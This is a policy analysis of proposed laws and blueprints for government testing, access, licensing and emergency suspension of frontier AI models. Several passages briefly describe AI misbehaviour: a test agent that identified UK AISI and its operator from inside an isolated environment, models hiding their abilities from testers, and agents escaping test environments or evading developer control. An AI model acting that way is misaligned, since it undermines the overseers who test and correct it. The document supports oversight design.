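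Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. The institute had this access because OpenAI agreed to give it. A company that expected an embarrassing result could decline, which is the main argument for giving an agency a legal right to test.

### What the Energy Department could demand

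The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* would give the government the clearest right to a model's contents. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, and it has not become law. It would require the Department of Energy to set up an evaluation program within 90 days. Developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part.

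The bill would require developers to provide, on request, whatever the program needed, including a system's underlying code, training data, weights, the interface or other software that runs it, and details of its training and architecture. Nobody could release a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

The department would use the material for classified testing, including attempts by expert teams to defeat the safeguards, and would give each developer a formal report. But a developer that took part and handed over what the department requested could release its model even if the results were alarming. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

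Access to models that stay inside a company is a weak point. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but criticizes it for not requiring companies to disclose a model before training it or using it internally. The bill may reach a little further than that. The duty to provide materials depends on a request from the department, not on a planned release, and the definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run. The department could therefore argue that it may ask about an unreleased model. But it would first have to learn that the model existed, and the bill doesn't require anyone to report it.

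The bill also doesn't mention interviews or inspections. Officials could receive all of a model's weights and still not know whether the company had ignored a warning from its own staff.

### What private verifiers could see

The FRONTIER Act would give access to the company as well as the model, but the access would go mainly to private organizations. An IVO could ask a very large developer for unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for its assessment, including for models that the company uses only internally. A developer that refused could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

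The clause on IVO access does not name weights, code or training data. An IVO could argue that "systems" includes them, and a developer could reply that running the model is enough. In its report, the IVO would have to describe any significant limits the developer put on its access, so officials would at least know where to press for more.

An IVO would send its reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit them first. The under secretary could also ask for the unredacted version and the material behind it, and could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check an IVO's findings. However, the bill's IVO provisions do not let government staff test a model themselves.

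To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had a sound plan for assessing developers. The under secretary would have to revoke the license in certain cases, including when models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Each year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

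An IVO would be largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. This immunity might persuade more organizations to enter a new and risky business, but a careless IVO could lose its license without owing victims any damages.

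The FRONTIER Act comes closest to expressly delaying detailed disclosure. Incident reporting would begin within about six months of the law's passage, but a very large developer would not need an IVO until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to do the work, or 90 days after the developer reached the top tier, whichever was later. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a license, and IVO access would never begin if no suitable organization applied. Even if the under secretary granted the first license on the day the rules were issued, access might not begin until about 18 months after the law passed.

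This delay is meant to give a market time to form, not to let officials learn from simple reports before they ask for more. Nothing the agency found in those reports could bring the date forward. Under the EU's AI Act, access does depend on what earlier disclosures show, since the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the documents it requested are insufficient. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has neither a delay nor such a condition, and would let the Energy Department ask for weights as soon as the program needed them.

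### ARI's government examiners

ARI would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market for private verification today. Evaluation teams would test models, including those used internally, against the federal standards and the danger thresholds in each company's own framework. A separate team, like the examiners the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks, would examine the company's safety practices.

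Testing and examinations catch different failures. Testing might show that a model had crossed a threshold and the company had done nothing about it, while an examination might show that the company had never run a test it had promised. Most examinations would follow a schedule, but an incident or a whistleblower's disclosure could prompt an extra one.

Examiners would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Under ARI's proposal, private organizations could eventually help check compliance, but only the government could judge the framework itself, since that judgment would shape the next set of federal standards.

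The work would shift in up to three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. In each area of risk, the government and one accredited IVO both examine the developer, which chooses the IVO.
3. Two IVOs examine the developer in each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Each of ARI's five risk areas could move through the phases at its own pace. Hacking might reach the final phase while manipulation remained entirely with the government. If all five were in the middle phase, a developer would undergo ten examinations in each cycle, five by the government and five by IVOs. One IVO could cover several areas if it were accredited in each.

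An area could move on only after an official named in the law, such as the secretary of commerce, certified that enough accredited capacity existed. The official would have to apply fixed criteria, making it harder to hand over the work just to save money. ARI does not specify the criteria, so it is hard to judge how demanding they are. Even in the final phase, the government would conduct a share of the examinations in every area so that its staff kept their skills and could check the IVOs' work. The plan would still function if no private market developed.

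To protect the IVOs' independence, developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the IVOs. A cap would also limit how much of an IVO's revenue could come from any one developer. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market. It would need to, because an IVO with only five clients would get at least 20% of its income from at least one of them and could not meet a lower cap.

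IVOs and government teams would both have to rotate among developers, and their staff would face restrictions on moving between jobs at the examiners and at developers. If two examinations of the same developer reached clearly different conclusions, the regulator would review them, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The main benefit of assigning the second IVO is that it would be easier to spot when a developer had chosen a lenient one.

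ARI's view of liability is nearly the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's. IVOs might have some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same area, partly to encourage them to enter the market. They would lose that protection as the public came to depend on their work. Developers would never gain immunity by passing an examination.

The blueprint specifies who would examine a company more precisely than what they could see. It describes testing models and inspecting practices, but it does not list weights, code or training data among the things examiners could access, and its phases do not widen access over time. A bill based on it would need a list like the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal text. Otherwise, the first examiners could spend months arguing over what they were entitled to see.

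| Arrangement | Documents | Running the model | Weights, code and training data | Staff and premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (statute) | On request | Yes, through an API or other means | Source code; weights and data not named | Not named in Article 92 |
| UK AISI (voluntary) | By agreement | By agreement, including unreleased models with safeguards off | By agreement | By agreement |
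| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | On request | Yes | Yes, on request | Not named |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Unredacted, for IVOs | IVOs have access to "systems" | Not named in the clause on IVO access | IVOs have access to personnel |
| ARI blueprint (August 2026) | Examiners inspect safety practices | Yes, including internal models | Not named | Examiners inspect safety practices |

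### Protecting what the agency learns

Companies will resist detailed access if their secrets could reach competitors through a public-records request. The FRONTIER Act exempts IVO reports and the material behind them from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request federal records. Its section on incident reports has no such exemption, although the under secretary must limit access to those reports to staff who need to see them. ARI would rely on FOIA's exemptions for trade secrets and proprietary information.

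An exemption can also hide information the public should have, so the FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to publish each IVO report and explain any redactions. If a federal or state official thought a redaction went too far, the under secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the full text in private.

Secure rooms protect material that is too sensitive to copy. Under the same bill, a company could make its annual compliance auditor read documents on the premises and could forbid note-taking, but it could impose only "reasonable" and "narrowly tailored" restrictions on an IVO. That limit is sensible because an examiner who cannot take notes will struggle to compare this year's results with last year's. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They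 also suggest having an AI system summarize or analyze information that the auditors may not see. The auditors would then have to trust that system, which would be harder if the company had built it.

Classification protects findings that would help an enemy, such as a working method for attacking a power grid, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill relies on it heavily. But only people with security clearances can read classified results, and the engineers who need to fix the model may not have clearance. Nguyen and colleagues want separate public, confidential and classified findings. They would define these categories before testing began, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has set its limits. They would also have a small group with clearances inside the intelligence agencies pass on information about threats, which could improve the tests without letting the government write them.

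None of these rules would stop a spy who broke into the agency. If the agency stored the weights of every leading model, a thief could steal them all at once instead of having to breach each company separately. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow the Energy Department to build such a collection but sets no security standard for it. Weights are also easier to steal than a physical object because a thief can copy them without removing anything.

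The models under test could be a threat too. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agency that tests models like GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off has to assume they can attack the network that holds them.

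The agency could reduce the danger by leaving the weights with the developer. Examiners could run their tests on the developer's computers, or use a secure connection to query a version with its safeguards turned off, as long as someone independent confirmed that they were testing the right model. The agency would need its own copy only for work that it could not trust the company to host. This would fit the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint, neither of which requires the government to store weights. The Energy Department could also do this under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which allows but does not require it to request weights.

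## When could it correct, block or license?

If an agency tests a model or examines its developer and gets a bad result, it might publish the result and leave the company to decide what to do, order the company to fix the fault, or block the release. Under the strictest designs, a company would need a license before it could start training a model.

The designs also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. If the agency only has a power to block, a company can release its model unless officials act in time, whereas a company that needs a license has to wait until they grant one. Most of the American proposals of 2026 would let a release go ahead unless the government acts, and none of them is law.

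### Tests without a veto

OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint is the mildest design with compulsory testing. Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to computers cleared for classified work. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release.

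CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but not require them. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. A later version would need a new evaluation only if it crossed set thresholds, so a small update would not restart the process.

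If CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it was short of staff or hardware, OpenAI's proposal would let the developer release the model without penalty. This protects companies from delays at CAISI, but a future Congress could also make the requirement ineffective by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing anything.

The blueprint's rule on government purchasing has more force. It would bar federal agencies from using a frontier system that had not received a recognized safety evaluation. A developer that released a model after a missed deadline might therefore lose its federal customers until someone tested the model, so a company with large government contracts would have a reason to wait.

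The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint lists obligations that must happen in sequence, without stating the prerequisites. The evaluations, the audits and the purchasing rule all depend on methods that do not exist yet. OpenAI says that CAISI must build its capacity first, but does not say who would decide when CAISI is ready or how readiness would be measured. The compulsory stage could therefore be put off indefinitely.

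### Orders to correct a fault

A corrective order would require a developer to fix a specific weakness, such as poor protection of its model weights, by a set date. An agency could issue one well before a disaster was close, without taking the model off the market. The European Commission already has a power of this kind under Article 93 of the AI Act.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, but asked for more tools to make companies close known gaps early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent. Suppose an IVO reports that a developer's monitoring would miss agents that leave their test environment. With a corrective order, the government could give the company 30 days to repair the monitoring, then check the repair and fine the company if it had done nothing.

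Representative Trahan's revisions of 19 November are the obvious place for a corrective power, but she released them as a section-by-section summary, with the bill text to follow. The wording will matter because such a power is weak if officials must first prove that a catastrophe is likely, or if the company can keep using the faulty system while it appeals.

Under the revision described in the summary, state laws that protect the public better than the federal one would also remain in force. The July text would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). With the revision, a state could let its own regulator order corrections even if Congress did not.

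Lau and colleagues reported that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, in November. It has sponsors from both parties, an advantage the FRONTIER Act may lose if Trahan goes ahead without her Republican co-author. Neither the SAFE AI Act nor Trahan's revisions have bill text yet, so no one can say what an agency could order under them.

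### A judge's order

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

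Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the companies and their models. The companies could pay them directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department. If officials agreed with the finding, they would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, because they could not do so themselves.

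The main limit is the word "imminent". After the Hugging Face breach, the government would have struggled to prove that a disaster on the required scale was about to follow. A serious weakness that might cause a catastrophe next year would not qualify either.

The October draft is also narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework named four kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI-accelerated AI development, and called for legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. The draft does not list accelerated AI development among its grounds for blocking a model.

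Under the draft, no other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, release or internal use. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, an AFP report in Yeni Şafak, says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two conflict only if the draft would not count as a strong law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

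### Release after a government review

The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, would make release depend on a review by the NSA. Before first releasing a covered model, or re-releasing it after substantial changes, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of 30 more. The company would generally have to make the changes the NSA recommended, such as a stronger filter on questions about pathogens, before it could release the model. If the government failed to finish the review in time, the company could go ahead with the release, MeriTalk reported.

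This default resembles OpenAI's, except that the NSA's advice would bind the developer and CAISI's would not. A recommendation not to release the model at all would amount to a veto, so the bill's effect depends heavily on what the NSA is allowed to recommend. The bill concerns release, so the NSA would not review a model that stayed inside the company unless the bill's definition of deployment includes internal use.

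### A wait before building the next model

Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines longer-term measures. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was judged unsafe. Evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and the company would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing its models.

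The most unusual element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A powerful new model could not help develop its successor for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study the model before it influenced the next one. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment.

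A wait would not stop a company's research. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, and an older version could keep doing that work during the wait. The company would lose only the extra speed from the new model. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A complete stop of three months would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, but a wait during which the older model kept working should use up much less.

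The rule would be hard to police because a new model can help develop its successor indirectly, by producing training data, grading another model's answers or writing ordinary software that researchers use. An exemption for safety work would make the boundary even less clear, since a better way of controlling a model can also make it more useful. To know whether the company had observed the waiting period, an agency would need the company's internal logs or evaluators on the premises.

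Those evaluators may get less access than the plan assumes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports much of the outline but reports that companies have not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. thezvi also suspects that a reluctant company could game any requirement for risk reports, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its own policy.

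Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and that he has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei has changed his position more on state law. His company's October draft would have overridden several kinds of state rules, but he now wants a federal act to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

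### Standards that can only rise

ARI's August blueprint would rely on binding minimum standards for the contents of every developer's safety framework. The regulator would set these standards and update them regularly, using the companies' published commitments, technical advice from CAISI, independent research and its own examiners' findings. It could penalize a developer that fell short.

ARI's rule would let the regulator change which techniques it required and raise the margin of safety, but never lower that margin. Suppose the first standard required safeguards that stopped 99% of attempts to extract instructions for a weapon. If researchers later found a cheaper method that worked equally well, the regulator could stop requiring the old one, but it could not accept a rate of 98%. The regulator could also add new areas of risk but not remove the five that Congress had written into the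 law.

A rule against ever lowering a safety standard would prevent companies from weakening their commitments when a rival pulls ahead, and it would protect the regulator from pressure to relax its standards. But an early mistake would be hard to undo. Tests change as models improve, and a 99% score on an easy test may represent less safety than 95% on a harder one, so officials could disagree about whether a new standard was lower than the old one. Regulators might also set the first standards cautiously, knowing they could not lower them later. Some companies might choose not to demonstrate a stronger safeguard, because the regulator could then require it of everyone.

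ARI would also require each framework to include conditions for stopping. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or release until they resolved the dispute. Delay would then hurt the company, whereas under OpenAI's plan it would weaken the review. ARI sets no deadline for resolving these disputes, so a slow regulator could hold up a model for a long time without formally blocking it.

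### Three licenses

ControlAI would require permission at three points. Its policy paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, into an independent regulator.

A developer would need a license to train a model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. In its application, the developer would have to explain how it would manage the risks and shut the system down if they became unacceptable.

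The owner of a data center would need a compute license if its machines could perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The owner would have to track the hardware and verify customers' identities, so that nobody could secretly rent enough computing power to train an unlicensed model.

A company that built a product on a licensed model would need an application license. To get one, it would declare the product's purpose and sector. Products very similar to ones already licensed would get automatic approval.

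Many organizations besides the leading companies would need the compute license. It would be required for about 100 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. Running at full speed, these chips would take more than three years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The low limit makes it harder to split a large training run among many small facilities, but it would also cover many facilities that pose little danger by themselves.

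ControlAI would also forbid AI systems, even models below the thresholds, from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments, or improving or developing other AI systems. In a version of the paper written for other countries, ControlAI proposes letting a regulator withdraw licenses, delete systems and pursue offenders under criminal law.

These bans would be much harder to apply now than when ControlAI proposed them. On a plain reading, the rule against AI improving AI would forbid the way Anthropic already writes most of its code. A ban on exceeding human intelligence would require an agreed test of general intelligence, which the paper does not supply. But of the designs described here, only ControlAI's would require a company to get permission before a dangerous model existed.

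| Design | Status | What the government could do | What happens if it does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | Company policy paper, June 2026 | Test a model and recommend changes | The developer may release the model after the deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unintroduced draft, October 2026 | Ask a judge to suspend a model | The model stays in use |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, November 2026 | Make release depend on changes | The developer may release the model after the review period |
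| Amodei's outline | Essay, November 2026 | Block an unsafe model; extend the wait | The wait ends after 60 to 90 days |
| ARI blueprint | Policy paper, August 2026 | Set binding standards and penalize breaches | A halt over a disputed safeguard continues |
| ControlAI's licenses | Policy paper | Refuse or withdraw a license | The developer may not start training |

### What would start or end a stage?

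The simplest trigger for new powers is a date. The EU, for example, imposed duties on developers in August 2025 and gave the Commission its enforcement powers a year later. Companies can prepare for a date, and officials cannot postpone it to please them. But the powers may take effect before anyone has worked out how to test the models.

OpenAI would wait until CAISI was capable enough, and Hassabis would wait until testing had proved reliable. This makes more technical sense, but a company that disliked compulsory tests could keep arguing, often with some justification, that they were not ready. A law could reduce this problem by naming an official to make the decision and setting criteria and a deadline for it.

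A test result could also trigger new duties. Under ARI's plan, each framework would state in advance which results required the company to add safeguards or notify the government. The duties would grow with the danger, but only if the tests detected it. If a model hid its abilities, or a tester allowed it too little computation, the agency could remain at an earlier stage than the facts justified.

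An incident is harder to dispute as a trigger for action, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials respond to one with graduated orders, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. But an incident is a poor trigger for preventive rules, because the first one may be what the rules were meant to prevent.

Congress could also keep the decision for itself. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Elected legislators would decide whether the program should grow, but they might not decide quickly. In January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 60 votes normally needed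 to end a filibuster, and the president can veto what they pass.

A sunset clause, by contrast, ends an agency's powers unless Congress renews them. ARI's whole system would expire nine years after becoming law, following staggered reviews of its parts and an examination of each function by the Government Accountability Office. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would last seven years, and CAISI's authority under H.R. 9363 would last five. The main duties for frontier developers in the June 2026 discussion draft would have lapsed after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

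Three years is very short for a new agency. If the agency took 18 months to license private verifiers, as it could under the FRONTIER Act, only half the period would remain for collecting evidence on whether they worked. Nine years allows several rounds of standards and a proper evaluation. But any sunset lets opponents end the system by blocking a renewal vote, possibly when models are far more dangerous than when it began. A law could require the same reviews without making the agency's survival depend on them.

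### Should the agency learn before it commands?

The argument for adding powers in stages starts with the difficulty of interpreting tests. An official who blocks a model needs to know what the test result shows, but good evaluators still reach different conclusions about the same model, as UK AISI and Irregular did with GPT-6 Astra. A new agency that blocked a harmless product on weak evidence could lose the courts' confidence and the companies' cooperation. OpenAI would therefore add responsibilities "incrementally", each with the staff and money to carry it out.

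The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models supports this argument. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the administration required its approval before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, citing a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. It disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The two sides started work on a common method for judging jailbreaks only after the order.

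Dean Ball's October 2025 proposal, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, allows the most time for learning. It combines disclosure duties for developers with a three-year period in which states could not pass certain kinds of AI law. Meanwhile, courts would deal with harm under existing liability law. This is reasonable for harms that courts can remedy afterward, but it offers much less protection against a catastrophe.

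The argument against staged powers is that the technology may advance faster than the stages. In June, Amodei observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He wrote then that more aggressive regulation might be needed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Less than six months later, he asked for a legal speed limit, and Congress had not yet enacted even the testing he had called for in June.

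In November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

If the trend continued for *t* months, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup>. The table shows this growth for some of the delays in the proposals.

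| Delay | Growth in time horizon | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 90-day wait | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 180-day rulemaking | 3.1 times | 84 hours |
| 18 months before verifiers gain access | 32 times | 864 hours |
| Two years | about 100 times | about 2,700 hours |

If an agency took 180 days to write its rules, models would by then be able to handle tasks three times as long as when it began. After two years, they would be able to handle tasks that take a person more than a year of full-time work.

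This doesn't mean the models would be 100 times as dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a longer time horizon does not directly show whether a model can help make a pathogen or will obey its developer. A model that succeeds half the time may also be too unreliable for some uses, including harmful ones.

The trend also can't safely be extended very far. Over ARI's nine years, the same formula gives 30 doublings and a time horizon of more than three million years, which has no practical meaning. Growth could slow because of a shortage of chips or data, or speed up if models get better at AI research. The calculation does not show that an agency would do better by issuing orders sooner, because an agency with poor tests would make its mistakes earlier.

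METR's finding that capabilities are becoming harder to measure weakens the case for waiting, though. If models improve faster than the tests, an agency that waits for mature measurement may wait forever. Congress could partly avoid this dilemma by passing the later powers at the start, with conditions attached. The agency could demand information and order simple corrections from the first day, when a mistake would be easy to reverse. It could gain the power to block after a date or test result specified in the law, without another vote. Licensing is harder to justify at the start, because it would stop every covered company from training until the agency knew how to judge an application.

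### Delay, capture and political misuse

Industry groups object to the cost of regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure concerns state laws rather than a federal review and, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, depends on the group's own assumptions. But a federal review could cause delays. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If each had needed a 30-day review, several reviews would have overlapped.

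Supporters of review can reply that a firm deadline limits the delay, and that minor updates can be exempt. A month is also shorter than the six weeks by which Anthropic chose to delay its own training. The reply is weaker for ControlAI's licenses and ARI's halts, which have no stated time limit.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the old charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan, arguing that rules for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. Anthropic's habit of drafting legislation gives the charge some weight. The usual reply is that start-ups below the thresholds have no duties, so the cost falls on the incumbents. That answers the complaint about cost better than the one about influence, because the largest companies would still know the most about the tests and have the most say in designing them.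 ARI accepts that the regulator needs the companies' expertise, but it would leave the final decision on every standard to the government.

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never discussed aligning the officials who would control it. The objection is serious because an administration could use safety as an excuse to punish a company it disliked. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026, four months before it forced the company to suspend its models. Those facts do not prove that the suspension was political, but without published criteria it is hard to rule out a political motive.

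The reply is that officials already have this power in practice, under vaguer rules. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases using criteria it had not specified. The Center for American Progress (2026) says the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for frontier models that same month but declined to publish it. A statute could at least require officials to state their reasons and let companies challenge their decisions in court.

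Anthropic's draft offers the most protection against misuse, because a judge would have to approve any suspension and no other agency could act alone. Those limits might also prevent the government from acting on a danger that was serious but not yet imminent. ControlAI relies instead on a commission whose members would serve staggered terms, with no more than half plus one from either party. That would make it harder for a president to turn the regulator against one company, but the paper describes no way for a company to appeal if the commission refused it a license.

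## When could it stop a model at once?

An emergency order temporarily restricts or stops a model because of an imminent severe risk. It can take effect before anyone outside the government has checked the evidence, and it can apply to a model already in use or still in training. It therefore needs its own legal test, time limit and form of court review.

Three American proposals from the summer of 2026 would create a power to stop a model at once: section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, ARI's blueprint and the AI Kill Switch Act. The blueprint is a policy paper, and the two acts are House bills that Congress has not passed. Each bill has sponsors from both parties, which should help it in the Senate, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*.

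### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. It covers every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but does not need the under secretary's agreement. Representative Trahan has not yet published the text of her revisions, so the July version is the one to examine.

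To stop a model at once, the secretary must find in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and must give the facts and main reasons. In the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, that means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. No harm needs to have happened yet. Property can be intangible, though a fall in share prices does not count. The incident must also involve one of the bill's listed dangers, which include a model evading control.

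The word "imminent" may limit section 8 less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which describes the risk rather than the disaster. A flaw that could cause a catastrophe next year is arguably a present risk today. On that reading, section 8 would apply much more broadly than Anthropic's draft bill, which requires the danger itself to be close. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add something, and a court might agree.

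If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish methods, so a secretary who never published any could skip the assessment.

An order must describe the conduct that creates the danger, set a timeline for compliance and state what would end the restrictions. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must also describe the fix. A partial order could let a company study a model on isolated computers but forbid it to connect the model to the internet. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This prevents a company from escaping an order by retraining the model under a new name, but it could also delay the company's whole next generation of models.

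The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination", not a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both by explaining in writing that the danger is too close to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The secretary cannot issue another order over the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

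The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The government must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The secretary, who issues the order, can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision on whether the order was justified.

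A developer that asked for a hearing on the tenth day might wait until day 40 for a decision. The secretary would then have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The developer would do better to apply at once, because the decision would come by day 30 and the provisional order would lapse seven days later unless a final order replaced it.

A final order requires the full written finding and lasts for 90 days. The secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding on the current facts for each renewal. A provisional order followed by a final one could stop a model for 135 days, and three renewals could extend that to 405. The secretary must lift the order sooner if the danger passes, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

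No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional. After the final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order would stay in force during the case unless the district court decided otherwise. The judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under that test, the judge would consider whether the secretary had reasoned sensibly from the evidence, rather than whether they would have made the same choice. On a plain reading, if the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer could lose 45 days' use of its model and never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

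Violating an order would cost up to $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $300 million. Anyone who willfully broke an order, or told others to break it, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an attempt to do so by other means. This would discourage improvised interventions like the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, but an official could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as espionage or export control. A court would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

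### ARI's 72-hour order

ARI would let senior officials in offices named by the law halt a model's development, internal use or release. They could also order specific safeguards or recall a model from service. Any such order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on a fast schedule, but would lapse if the court had not ruled by a set deadline, which ARI does not specify.

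To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". In American law, substantial evidence usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, so this standard is not very demanding either. ARI does not define "severe harm", so a bill based on the blueprint would have to.

The bigger difference from section 8 is that ARI's plan requires the government to bring the case to court, and to do so within three days. Under section 8, the company must bring it and may have to wait more than six weeks to do so.

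### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

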